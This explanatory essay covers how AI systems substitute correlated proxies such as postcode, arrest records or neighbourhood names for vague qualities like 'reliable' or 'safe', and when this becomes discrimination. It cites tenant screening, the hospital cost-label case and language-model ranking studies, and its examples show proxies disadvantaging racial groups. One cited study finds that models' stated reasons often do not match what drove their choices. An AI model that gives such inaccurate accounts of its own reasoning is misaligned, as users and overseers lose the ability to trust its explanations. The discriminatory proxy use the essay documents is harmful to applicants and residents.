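# How AI systems turn vague instructions into correlated stand-ins, and when that becomes discrimination

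## From a vague request to something a machine can measure

Landlords, employers, lenders and private users now ask AI systems for things that no database records, such as a reliable tenant, a good neighbourhood or a job candidate who fits the company's culture. The system has to rely on information it does have, such as a payment record or a postcode, that tends to correlate with what the user wants. The same information may also correlate with race, sex, age or disability. These are protected attributes, which means the law forbids basing certain decisions on them. Computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and lawyers all have a part in explaining how this substitution happens, how far the evidence supports it and when it amounts to discrimination.

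A letting agent with forty applications for one flat types "shortlist reliable tenants" into an AI system. This is a vague directive, an instruction that names a quality without saying what observable facts count as evidence of it. Nobody could carry it out as it stands, because an application file holds an income, some previous addresses, and perhaps a credit score and a reference, but has no field for reliability. The word could also mean paying on time or looking after the flat, and some tenants do only one of these. If the agent doesn't say which matters more, whoever built the system or the patterns it learned in training will determine what counts as reliable.

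Commercial products already make this decision. *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes tenant-screening tools that combine credit and criminal history, employment, income, rent payments and evictions. Some of them use machine learning to predict how reliable a renter will be, and show the landlord a score or a recommendation. Advocacy groups told GAO that the tools may not disclose which data went into a recommendation or how much each item counted. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* reports that landlords sometimes see only the score or recommendation. A landlord can therefore act on a tool's definition of reliability without knowing what it is.

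People also have to interpret a vague word like "reliable", and they don't always do it well. Three researchers interviewed and observed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC. According to the summary in NLIHC's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021), renters often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial and ethnic stereotypes to count as "good tenants". When a machine replaces a landlord who judges renters this way, it replaces an interpretation of "reliable" that was already influenced by stereotypes.

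### From the quality to the data

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. They call such a thing a construct. Here, the construct is the quality the user requested. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the social scientists' account of measurement to computer systems. In that account, turning a construct into a number requires an operationalisation, which is a choice, made before any data are used, of observable facts by which to measure or rank the quality.

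Jacobs and Wallach's simplest social example is socioeconomic status, meaning a person's social and economic position. An analyst might measure it using the income on file. This assumes that status matches true income and that the income on file is accurate. Either assumption can fail on its own. A wealthy artist with a small income has a higher status than that income suggests. To show how recorded income can be wrong, Jacobs and Wallach describe Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which measured income over monthly periods counted from the date a person claimed. Someone with monthly pay of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

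Reliability works the same way. Suppose the agent's system ranks applicants by the number of late rent payments in the past two years. Whoever chose that measure assumed that paying late is the same as being unreliable, or at least goes with it, and that the ledger records lateness correctly. A tenant whose wages arrive on the fifth and whose rent is due on the first will look unreliable every month. Applicants who have never rented before have no payment record, so the system needs some rule for ranking them.

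*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) puts an explicit definition, called the systematised concept, between the loose idea and the measuring instrument. For the letting agent, the loose idea is everything people might mean by "reliable". The definition might be "pays the full rent within a week of the due date and stays for the agreed term". The instrument is the rule or model that turns a file into a score, and the scores are the measurements. The definition matters because a landlord or a tenants' union can argue about it, whereas few of them can argue with a scoring rule. Wallach and colleagues are writing about tests of generative AI, where they find that developers often appear to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. The same happens in the agent's six-line chat with an AI system, with even less on record about what happened in between.

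The quality of the result depends on its construct validity, which is how well the measurements capture what someone set out to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that must be supported with several kinds of evidence. Two of their tests are especially useful here.

A measure has content validity if it includes what belongs to the quality being measured and leaves out what does not. Judging tenants by late payments leaves out damage, noise and early departure. A general credit score has the opposite problem, because it includes debts that may have little to do with rent. Two Black applicants who held housing vouchers made roughly this complaint against the screening company SafeRent. According to GAO, they alleged that its score relied on credit history and non-housing debts but failed to account for vouchers as a reliable source of income. The case ended in a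 settlement, which a court approved in December 2024, so the allegation was never proven.

A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't track something else more closely than it should. If reliability scores rose and fell with applicants' wealth far more than reliability itself plausibly does, the score would probably be measuring wealth. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Many hospitals used models that measured a patient's need by the cost of their care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, although Black Americans' health would suggest, if anything, the opposite pattern. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had different access to care.

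Agreement between two scores is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. Jacobs and Wallach point out that tools for predicting reoffending will tend to agree if they all count arrests as crimes. Two tenant scores that both count eviction filings would agree for the same reason, whether or not filings are a good measure of a tenant.

### Two senses of "proxy"

A proxy is an attribute that stands in for another with which it is correlated. Late payments are a proxy for reliability, the quality the landlord asked for. In a city where neighbourhoods divide along racial lines, postcode is a proxy for race, a protected attribute. Writers on AI use "proxy" for both relations, which leads to confused arguments. A landlord may defend a field as a sensible proxy for reliability while a critic attacks it as an obvious proxy for race, and both may be right.

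One field can easily be a proxy for both. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, imagines an employer who measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years. Salary is presumably related to quality, but it also reflects the pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups, so the employer would be treating those gaps as differences in merit. Postcode can do the same for the letting agent if arrears really are more common in some districts. Eviction records are a harder case because they look so relevant. Advocacy groups told GAO that Black and Hispanic applicants are overrepresented in the housing courts, so a rule that rejects anyone with a record may exclude them disproportionately.

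A protected attribute can also be the proxy. An agent who prefers older applicants because they believe older people pay on time is using age as a proxy for reliability. Tschantz (2022) observes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that most of the technical literature is concerned with the reverse, where an innocent-looking variable stands in for a protected one.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

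Tschantz distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race, which describes a correlation in the world, from the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race, which describes what the model does. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) builds its legal framework on this difference.

Proxy capacity is how well one can recover a protected attribute from a given input. It comes in degrees and depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable whose correlation with the protected attribute is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and asks which of these counts for a hiring tool that sells mostly in Atlanta. Proxy capacity also depends on what other inputs are available. The language a family speaks at home is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants if one also knows which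 country they live in. A modest average association can also hide particular values that identify the attribute almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues examined a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and found that the association between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Yet the relationship values "husband" and "wife" identify sex almost without exception.

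Proxy use is how far a system's decision depends on the input. The most direct check is to change that input and keep everything else the same. If *m* is the model, *p* and *p′* are two values of the input and *x* is everything else in the file, the input has influence whenever *m*(*p*, *x*) ≠ *m*(*p′*, *x*) for some *x*. This check can miss indirect dependence. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a great deal to years of programming experience. Editing the subject in the file would barely change the score. But if the applicant had really studied something else, their years of experience would probably have been different, and so would the score.

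A system can have a capacity without using it. A machine-learning system could probably predict skin colour from photographs of faces, as Weerts and colleagues note, but not every system with access to such photographs necessarily relies on skin colour. For example, a letting system might store applicants' identity photographs but not use them to rank applicants.

The reverse case requires a mistaken belief. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that migrants favour a certain email provider and tells the system to mark down anyone who uses it. Every group uses the provider equally, so the ranking now depends on an email address that can't help identify migrants. Tschantz is undecided about such cases. Decisions based on false stereotypes still harm people needlessly, but if belief alone can make something a proxy, he writes, then "bigots get to think proxies into existence".

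Even together, capacity and use don't show that anything is wrong. A genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia will rely heavily on the test. Tschantz finds it odd to call this proxy discrimination, and he is surely right, because the test is directly relevant to the disease and race adds nothing to the explanation.

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means disadvantaging a protected group through a neutral practice without adequate justification. These are close to what Europeans call direct and indirect discrimination, respectively.

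### The comparison with human judgement

People make a similar swap, which the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick called attribute substitution in their chapter *Representativeness Revisited* (2012, first published in 2002). A person who has to judge one attribute, the target, instead judges a related one that comes to mind more readily, and gives the answer as if it were about the target. Asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year, people may in effect report how easily they can think of one that did.

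Kahneman (2018), the online text of a 2002 Nobel lecture, describes a strict test of whether people judge likelihood by resemblance. Participants read a sketch of Tom W., a graduate student with tidy habits, dull prose and little feeling for others. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. They had been told that the sketch was based on tests of doubtful validity. Because the evidence was so poor, they should have relied on the size of the fields, and the experimenters had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the smaller ones. Instead, the likelihood rankings followed the resemblance rankings, with a correlation of 0.97.

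Language models sometimes do something close to this. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the lengths. The models' own figures gave the right ranking more often than their direct answers did. The direct answers were influenced by how famous each item was, which one the question mentioned first, and how strongly its name was associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, these cues predicted the choice better than the models' own figures. The larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, relied more on the figures, particularly where the figures were accurate, and step-by-step reasoning made models of every size rely on them more. The shortcut therefore looks less like a fixed trait of language models than a tendency of small models that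 answer without reasoning step by step.

A river has an actual length, so an estimate made with a mental shortcut can be checked and corrected. Reliability has no correct answer of this kind until someone defines it, so a stand-in is unavoidable, and the most one can ask is that it be a good one. An agent who deliberately chooses late payments as the measure has not fallen for an illusion. The two kinds of substitution also have different causes. People make the substitutions Kahneman describes because the substitute comes easily to mind, while a trained predictor uses an attribute because it correlated with the recorded outcome in past data.

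The comparison also fails because a scoring formula cannot notice that it has substituted one attribute for another. In Kahneman's account, people who make this substitution understand the question but don't realize they have answered a different one, and when they do realize it, they adjust the answer or drop it. A language model can at least give reasons for its choices, but those reasons may not be accurate. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examined choices about drugs, policy and software, and found that the attribute a model named as its reason matched the one that appeared to drive its choice 61% of the time. The researchers inferred the real driver from a statistical model of the choices, so some of the mismatch may be error in their inference. Even so, an agent who asks the system why it shortlisted someone should not assume the answer shows what the ranking depended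 on.

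## How trained predictors come to rely on a correlated attribute

A trained predictor learns from records of past cases. Each record holds inputs, such as an applicant's income and address, and a label, the recorded outcome the system should learn to predict, such as whether the tenant paid late. Training adjusts a formula until its predictions come close to the labels. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that this procedure starts from no theory about which inputs ought to matter. It treats an input that causes the outcome the same way as one that is only correlated with it.

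A correlated attribute can come to drive a system's predictions in two ways. The designer may pick a label that differs from the quality the user asked for, so the system learns to predict the wrong thing. Or the label may be fine, but the designer withholds a protected attribute that helps predict it, and the system instead uses other inputs that correlate with that attribute.

### Choosing the wrong label

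The best-known example of a badly chosen label comes from hospital programmes that measured patients' needs by the cost of their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using patient data from 2013 to 2015. Hospitals' tools may have changed since then, but the researchers had access to the inputs, predictions and label of a system in live use, which outsiders rarely get.

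The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The system gave each patient a risk score every year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

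The system did not receive patients' race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Checking the predictions against actual spending would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to Black patients' interactions with the health system, including mistrust and doctors' biases. A system that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and better cost predictions would not help.

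To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
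|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled from the first row to the last, even though all three labels are defensible and all three models were reasonably good at finding expensive and sick patients. A designer who compared the models only on accuracy could easily have treated the choice of label as a technical detail.

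Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

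Researchers have since treated the case as one instance of a general problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a causal account of the problem, in which *Y*\* is the requested quality and *Y* is the recorded label that stands in for it. Building a predictor then takes a measurement model, which links *Y* to *Y*\*, and a prediction model, which estimates *Y* from the inputs. Designers who simply train on *Y* assume that *Y* and *Y*\* are the same.

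Only the prediction model can be tested in the usual way, by comparing its output with cases left out of training. A landlord can check whether a system predicts late payment by waiting to see who pays late, but this cannot show whether late payment is a good measure of reliability, which is a question of construct validity. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, which involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns would remain. Nearly all the concerns about the hospital system would remain.

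The label can also mislead because past decisions affect what gets recorded. Four of the five sources of bias in the causal account work this way, and letting a flat can involve all of them:

- **Selective labels.** Landlords see payment records only for the applicants they accepted, so the data don't show how the others would have paid.
- **Selection bias.** If past landlords turned away most applicants from one group, the system has few examples of that group and will probably predict less well for its members.
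- **Intervention effects.** A landlord who moves a tenant's due date to just after payday may turn a late payer into a punctual one. The record then shows the effect of the help and hides the need for it.
- **Confounding.** A landlord may have accepted someone because of a remark at the viewing that also says something about how they pay. No field holds the remark, so standard statistical corrections cannot fully repair the other problems.

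### When an extra input makes a bad label worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a label differs systematically from the real outcome, an extra input can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the real outcome worse. This is a problem for designers, who often give a system every input they have on the theory that a useless one will do no harm.

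Suppose landlords in one district record a payment as late after a day, landlords elsewhere wait a week, and where people live has no effect on how punctual they are. Two applicants each have three late marks, and one of them comes from the strict district. That applicant has probably been more punctual, since it takes less lateness to get three marks there. But they are more likely to get marks in future if they stay in the district. If the designer adds district to the inputs, the system will correctly predict more marks for this applicant, and the agent will wrongly conclude that they are less reliable.

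Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but risk assessment tools learn from arrest records, and the same behaviour leads to more arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods. In a simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, a model that used both neighbourhood and past arrests always predicted future arrests better than a model that used past arrests alone. But when neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour, the model without it predicted future crime better.

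They also prove a general condition. Let *Y* be the real outcome, *Y′* the recorded label, *Z* the extra input and *X* all the other inputs, and assume that the predictions are linear in *Z*. Leaving *Z* out gives predictions of *Y* that are at least as good, measured by average squared error, whenever

sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*).

In words, the designer should drop *Z* if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, its correlation with the label has the opposite sign from its correlation with the real outcome. The designer can calculate the right-hand side from the data. The left-hand side involves *Y*, which nobody has recorded, so its sign has to come from an argument about how the data arose. This makes the result hard to apply mechanically, but the result does show that someone has to make that argument and that measuring accuracy on the label can't replace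 it.

### When other inputs replace a withheld attribute

The second problem remains even with a perfect label. Suppose the letting agent cares only about late payment, and the ledger is accurate. There are 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and group is a protected attribute. The city has a North zone, where 80% of A and 20% of B live, and a South zone, where everyone else lives. In both zones, 20% of A and 40% of B have unstable incomes. Half of the people with unstable incomes pay late, and nobody else does.

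| | Applicants | Unstable income | Pay late | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, North | 400 | 80 | 40 | 10% |
| Group A, South | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Group B, North | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| Group B, South | 400 | 160 | 80 | 20% |
| Everyone, North | 500 | 120 | 60 | 12% |
| Everyone, South | 500 | 180 | 90 | 18% |

Within each group, zone predicts nothing. Members of A pay late 10% of the time wherever they live, and members of B 20% of the time. But the designer has removed group from the data, as the law may seem to require, so the system sees only the last two rows. There, people in the South pay late half as often again as people in the North. The whole difference comes from who lives where:

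18% − 12% = (20% − 10%) × (80% − 20%) = 6 percentage points.

The first bracket is the difference between the groups' late rates. The second is the difference between B's share of the South and its share of the North. If either were zero, zone would be useless as a predictor. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. When a model leaves out a predictive variable, any input correlated with that variable picks up part of its effect.

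The agent then shortlists everyone in the North, which includes 400 members of group A (80% of the group) and 100 members of group B (20%). Group B has 300 members with stable incomes, none of whom would pay late, but the agent rejects the 240 of them who live in the South. It shortlists 120 people with unstable incomes because they live in the North.

The shortlist does benefit the agent, because 12% of the applicants on it would pay late, compared with 15% of all applicants. A test on new applicants would correctly show that zone improves the system's predictions. Choosing a better label fixed most of the hospital problem, but it would not help here because the label already records exactly what the agent wants.

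### Predicting because of group membership

Prince and Schwarcz call a practice with a disparate impact "proxy discrimination" only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because* it disadvantages one group more. The decision-maker need not intend this or even know about it. Zone is useful only because it sorts applicants by group, so it meets the definition.

Their main illustration is a life insurer whose system charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Its members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. The system is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information. Membership probably isn't serving as a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it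 would predict claims just as well among customers of the same race.

This suggests testing a suspect input by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the input still predicts anything. In the tenant example, the difference between zones drops from six points to none. Weerts and colleagues describe a case where the input should still predict. A hiring system scores the vocabulary in application letters, which reflects education. If education also makes people less religious, the system will put religious applicants at a disadvantage. But vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, and would still do so among applicants of the same religion.

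The test is harder to apply in practice because some training methods spread weight across all the inputs that correlate with the outcome. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights. It might leave some weight on zone even when the data includes group, although zone then adds no information. A small leftover weight is therefore weak evidence that an input matters in its own right.

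The answer can also be disputed for real inputs. Car and home insurers in the US use credit information to set prices, and critics say it works as a proxy for race or income. Prince and Schwarcz accept that this practice almost certainly disadvantages poor and minority customers. But they read much of the available evidence as showing that credit information predicts claims because it reflects how careful people are. If so, the practice has a disparate impact without being proxy discrimination in their sense.

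### Why more data does not help by itself

Prince and Schwarcz argue that if a designer also removes an obvious proxy, such as zone in the tenant example, the system turns to less obvious ones, such as shopping or viewing habits. Suppose the file also shows which supermarket each applicant uses, and in each zone 80% of A and 20% of B use the same chain. Choice of supermarket has nothing to do with rent. If the designer deletes zone, a system that uses supermarket instead produces the same 12% and 18%.

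Keeping both inputs makes the imbalance between the groups worse. Of the 340 applicants who live in the North and use the chain, 320 are from A and 20 are from B, and 10.6% of the set pay late. Another 340 live in the South and shop elsewhere, 20 from A and 320 from B, and 19.4% of them pay late. The remaining 320 are split evenly between the groups, and 15% of them pay late. If the agent shortlists only the set with the lowest late rate, 94% of the shortlist will be from group A, compared with 80% with zone alone.

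With more inputs of this kind, the predictions approach 10% for members of A and 20% for members of B, the same predictions the system would have made if the designer had not withheld group. A stronger model gets there with fewer inputs because it is better at combining weak clues. Weerts and colleagues make the general point that if the outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

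If the file also recorded whether each applicant's income is stable, the system would learn that, in both groups and both zones, 50% of people with unstable incomes pay late and nobody else does. Zone, supermarket and group would then add nothing to the prediction, and the agent could select on income stability instead of zone. The groups would still not fare equally, since members of B have unstable incomes more often, but the 240 reliable members of B in the South would no longer lose out because of where they live.

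Whether better data can help therefore depends on why the protected attribute predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz separate three situations:

- **Indirect.** The attribute predicts only because it correlates with a cause that someone could measure but hasn't put in the data. The tenant example is of this kind. So is their example of a job that calls for tall people, where a system without applicants' heights may use viewing habits as a proxy for sex, and sex as a proxy for height.
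- **Opaque.** The attribute correlates with a cause that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to quantify. Devices that record sudden braking are starting to change that, and insurers who use them may no longer need a proxy for sex.
- **Causal.** The attribute itself brings about the outcome. The gene variant behind Huntington's disease is close to a pure case, because people who have it essentially always develop the disease. An insurer's system without the test result could turn to family history or visits to a support group's website, and no further measurement would make the gene irrelevant.

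Real attributes rarely fit just one of these. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through biology, partly through measurable habits such as smoking, and partly through social roles that are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz accept that it may be impossible to say in advance how much a given system will rely on a proxy.

They nevertheless call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a predictive trait and no permitted data can capture its predictive power more directly. They argue this from how training works, mostly using hypothetical cases, and they assume that the other inputs contain enough information to infer the trait. A letting system that holds only an income and two references may contain little such information. For systems that take in browsing histories, location data or whole documents, "virtually inevitable" seems about right.

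### When the label is biased and the attribute is recoverable

The two problems can also occur together. The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and later abandoned, as Reuters reported in October 2018. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, cites it as an example of a model that learned from biased hiring decisions. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". If past hiring decisions favoured men, they were a poor label for an applicant's quality, and sex helped predict that label whether or not it was related to job performance. The word "women's" was then a proxy for sex.

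Isley and colleagues reproduced this effect under controlled conditions, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased scores by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points. They turned the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained models to predict the biased scores from these embeddings. The inputs included no field for gender.

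The embeddings revealed it anyway. Given one man and one woman, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers had language models rewrite each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They derived a formula for the average gap between the predicted scores of the two versions:

gap = −0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912.

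The 0.912 is how much more likely the male version looked to come from a man, judging by the embeddings. The −0.67 is a small tilt towards the female versions that existed before the researchers added any bias. With *b* at 1, the male version of the same application would score about 1.2 points higher. The formula matched the measured gaps almost perfectly. It also shows that the bias in the label and the gender information in the inputs multiply each other, so the biased label does no harm of this kind if the inputs reveal nothing about gender. When *b* reached 2.5, admitting the top 20% left almost no women in the class, and the true scores of those admitted also fell.

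The researchers chose the size of the bias themselves, so the experiment shows how a model passes bias on, not how biased real admissions are. They also tested the obvious remedy by removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications before making the embeddings. Models could still identify the woman in a pair 81.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting "women's" from every résumé would therefore probably not have fixed a tool like Amazon's.

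## What language models put in place of "safe", "happy" or "a good area"

A designer picked the hospital system's label, even if it was a poor choice. But when someone moving to Chicago asks a chatbot for a safe area, the model names five neighbourhoods even though neither the developer nor the user has said whether "safe" means few murders, busy streets or good lighting.

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Words like "safe", "quiet" and "family-friendly" appear around some place names more often than others, and the model's parameters come to reflect this. When a request contains "safe", those patterns make some names more probable answers than others. The model's working definition of "safe" is therefore spread across the whole network, and nobody can look it up as they could a scoring formula.

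A language model can also use a different stand-in for each request. A tenant-screening system trained on late payments predicts late payments for every applicant, whereas a language model's answer depends on everything in the prompt. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) points out that this includes details the user never meant as instructions. If a parent and a student both ask for "a good area", the model may favour schools for the parent and nightlife for the student, which is probably what they want. But for the same reason, the meaning it gives to "good" can also vary with the user's race.

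Users seldom find out which meaning the model used. They see a list of names, perhaps with a few appealing reasons. They would need to compare it with other people's lists to notice that the criteria had changed.

### Twenty million forced choices

Researchers can study these hidden criteria by asking a model for many comparisons and looking for patterns in its answers. For *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and a separate instruction told the model to reply with one name only. The queries compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods on 311 qualities, such as safety and stinginess.

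They asked the model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A place gained a point if the model picked it both times and lost one if the model picked the other place both times. Its score didn't change if the answers conflicted. For 197 countries, this took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per quality.

The model gave the same answer 97% of the time when a query was repeated, so its choices were not random. But they didn't form a consistent order. The model could pick country A over B and B over C without picking A over C. A formula that gives each country a single score can't produce that pattern. The model probably has no single hidden scale of safety or beauty, and what counts may depend on which two places the user mentions.

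The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* reports that richer regions tended to rank higher on both highly subjective questions and more objective ones. Kerche and colleagues describe five overlapping biases that they think produce the rankings.

| Bias | What influences the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | How much easily collected text exists about a place | France ranks first for "artsy" people, and much of Africa ranks near the bottom |
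| Pattern | How often a place's name appears with certain words | Rich countries rank high for "smarter", and Chad ranks last |
| Averaging | One familiar association that survives when the model condenses many sources | Iran ranks first for poetry traditions |
| Trope | A cultural stereotype | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", ranks first for "better vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable that replaces a quality that is hard to measure | States that resemble each other in income and life expectancy rank high for happiness |

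Kerche and colleagues' main example of proxy bias is a map of which US states have "a happier population". The top states cluster on the Pacific coast and in New England, and the Deep South ranks lowest. They think the map resembles rankings by life expectancy, outdoor recreation and median income. If they are right, the model equates happiness with wealth, long life and access to the outdoors, and gives little weight to happiness that comes from community.

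For "entrepreneurial spirit", the United States and Israel score highly, and the suggested proxy is venture capital density. English-language media often report start-up counts and funding totals but are much less likely to cover someone who runs an unregistered repair business in Lagos, however ambitious that person is.

Both explanations are plausible, but Kerche and colleagues say that their discussion is interpretive and that they did not measure how the rankings correlate with other metrics. This is a serious limitation because rich states also tend to have longer life expectancy, so the happiness map could fit either proxy. The map could also reflect neither if people write "happy" more often about Hawaii than about Mississippi, which would be pattern bias. Even a strong correlation with income would not show that the model uses income as a proxy without a test that changes only the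 model's information about a state's income.

When asked which neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro have more beautiful people, the model favoured areas with more white or affluent residents. It also treated the same kinds of areas more favourably when asked where people were uglier, more ignorant or smellier. Kerche and colleagues class this as trope bias because the model appears to repeat stereotypes rather than use a statistic. A neighbourhood's race or wealth is still a proxy in the broader sense, because it stands in for its residents' looks. Race and wealth overlap so much in these cities that the rankings can't show which matters more.

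Forcing a model to choose reveals associations that an ordinary conversation might soften. When the researchers asked ChatGPT's web interface for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. Even when the model was told to pick one, ties and refusals made up about 16% of the country comparisons, and were most common for insulting questions about traits such as ugliness or stupidity. Kerche and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from training in which people rate a model's answers. Such training may keep an association out of a model's answers without removing it from the model.

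### What "safe" depends on

Safety can be tested more strictly than happiness because cities publish crime records. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They identified each neighbourhood by its name, its coordinates or both. If a model were looking up the risk at a location, coordinates should work about as well as a name.

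With coordinates alone, six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating to every location in Chicago, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 points. GPT-4o's ratings varied noticeably. With names, the standard deviation ranged from 0.20 to 1.67 across the seven models.

A neighbourhood's name carries real information about crime. In Chicago, every model rated high-crime neighbourhoods as less safe, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.80. But names also lowered the ratings more in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. Chicago is so segregated that the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate correlate at 0.75, so the data can't show whether the models were responding to crime alone.

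Crime is easier to separate from the share of Hispanic residents in Los Angeles, where all seven models gave lower ratings to more Hispanic neighbourhoods even after Nguyen and Lin controlled for crime and income. They estimate that GPT-4o-mini would rate a neighbourhood that is 78% Hispanic 1.14 points less safe than one that is 11% Hispanic with the same crime rate and average income. For DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, the estimated gap is 1.35 points. The researchers also matched 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates, and every model rated the more Hispanic one less safe on average.

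These comparisons could miss other differences between neighbourhoods, such as how busy the streets are after dark. Recorded crime also partly reflects where police patrol, so Nguyen and Lin compared homicides, which are nearly always recorded, with offences such as trespass, whose recorded numbers depend more on police activity. The models' caution followed homicides more closely.

Two further experiments with GPT-4o-mini suggest that the name itself matters. In the first, the researchers placed Chicago's neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", and the ratings barely changed. In the second, they told the model how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city. This weakened but did not remove the link between the name's effect and the share of Black residents in Chicago, and the corresponding link in Los Angeles became slightly stronger.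 Giving the model the relevant fact did not stop it from relying on the stand-in.

Hiding a neighbourhood's name would not solve the problem either. The models use the name as the source of both their useful information about crime and their stereotypes, so without it most of them could hardly distinguish one neighbourhood from another.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

The stand-in can disadvantage people looking for a home as well as those who already live in a neighbourhood. US fair housing law prohibits racial steering, which means directing home-seekers towards or away from areas because of their race. Estate agents can do this without refusing anyone a home, by showing people of different races homes in different areas.

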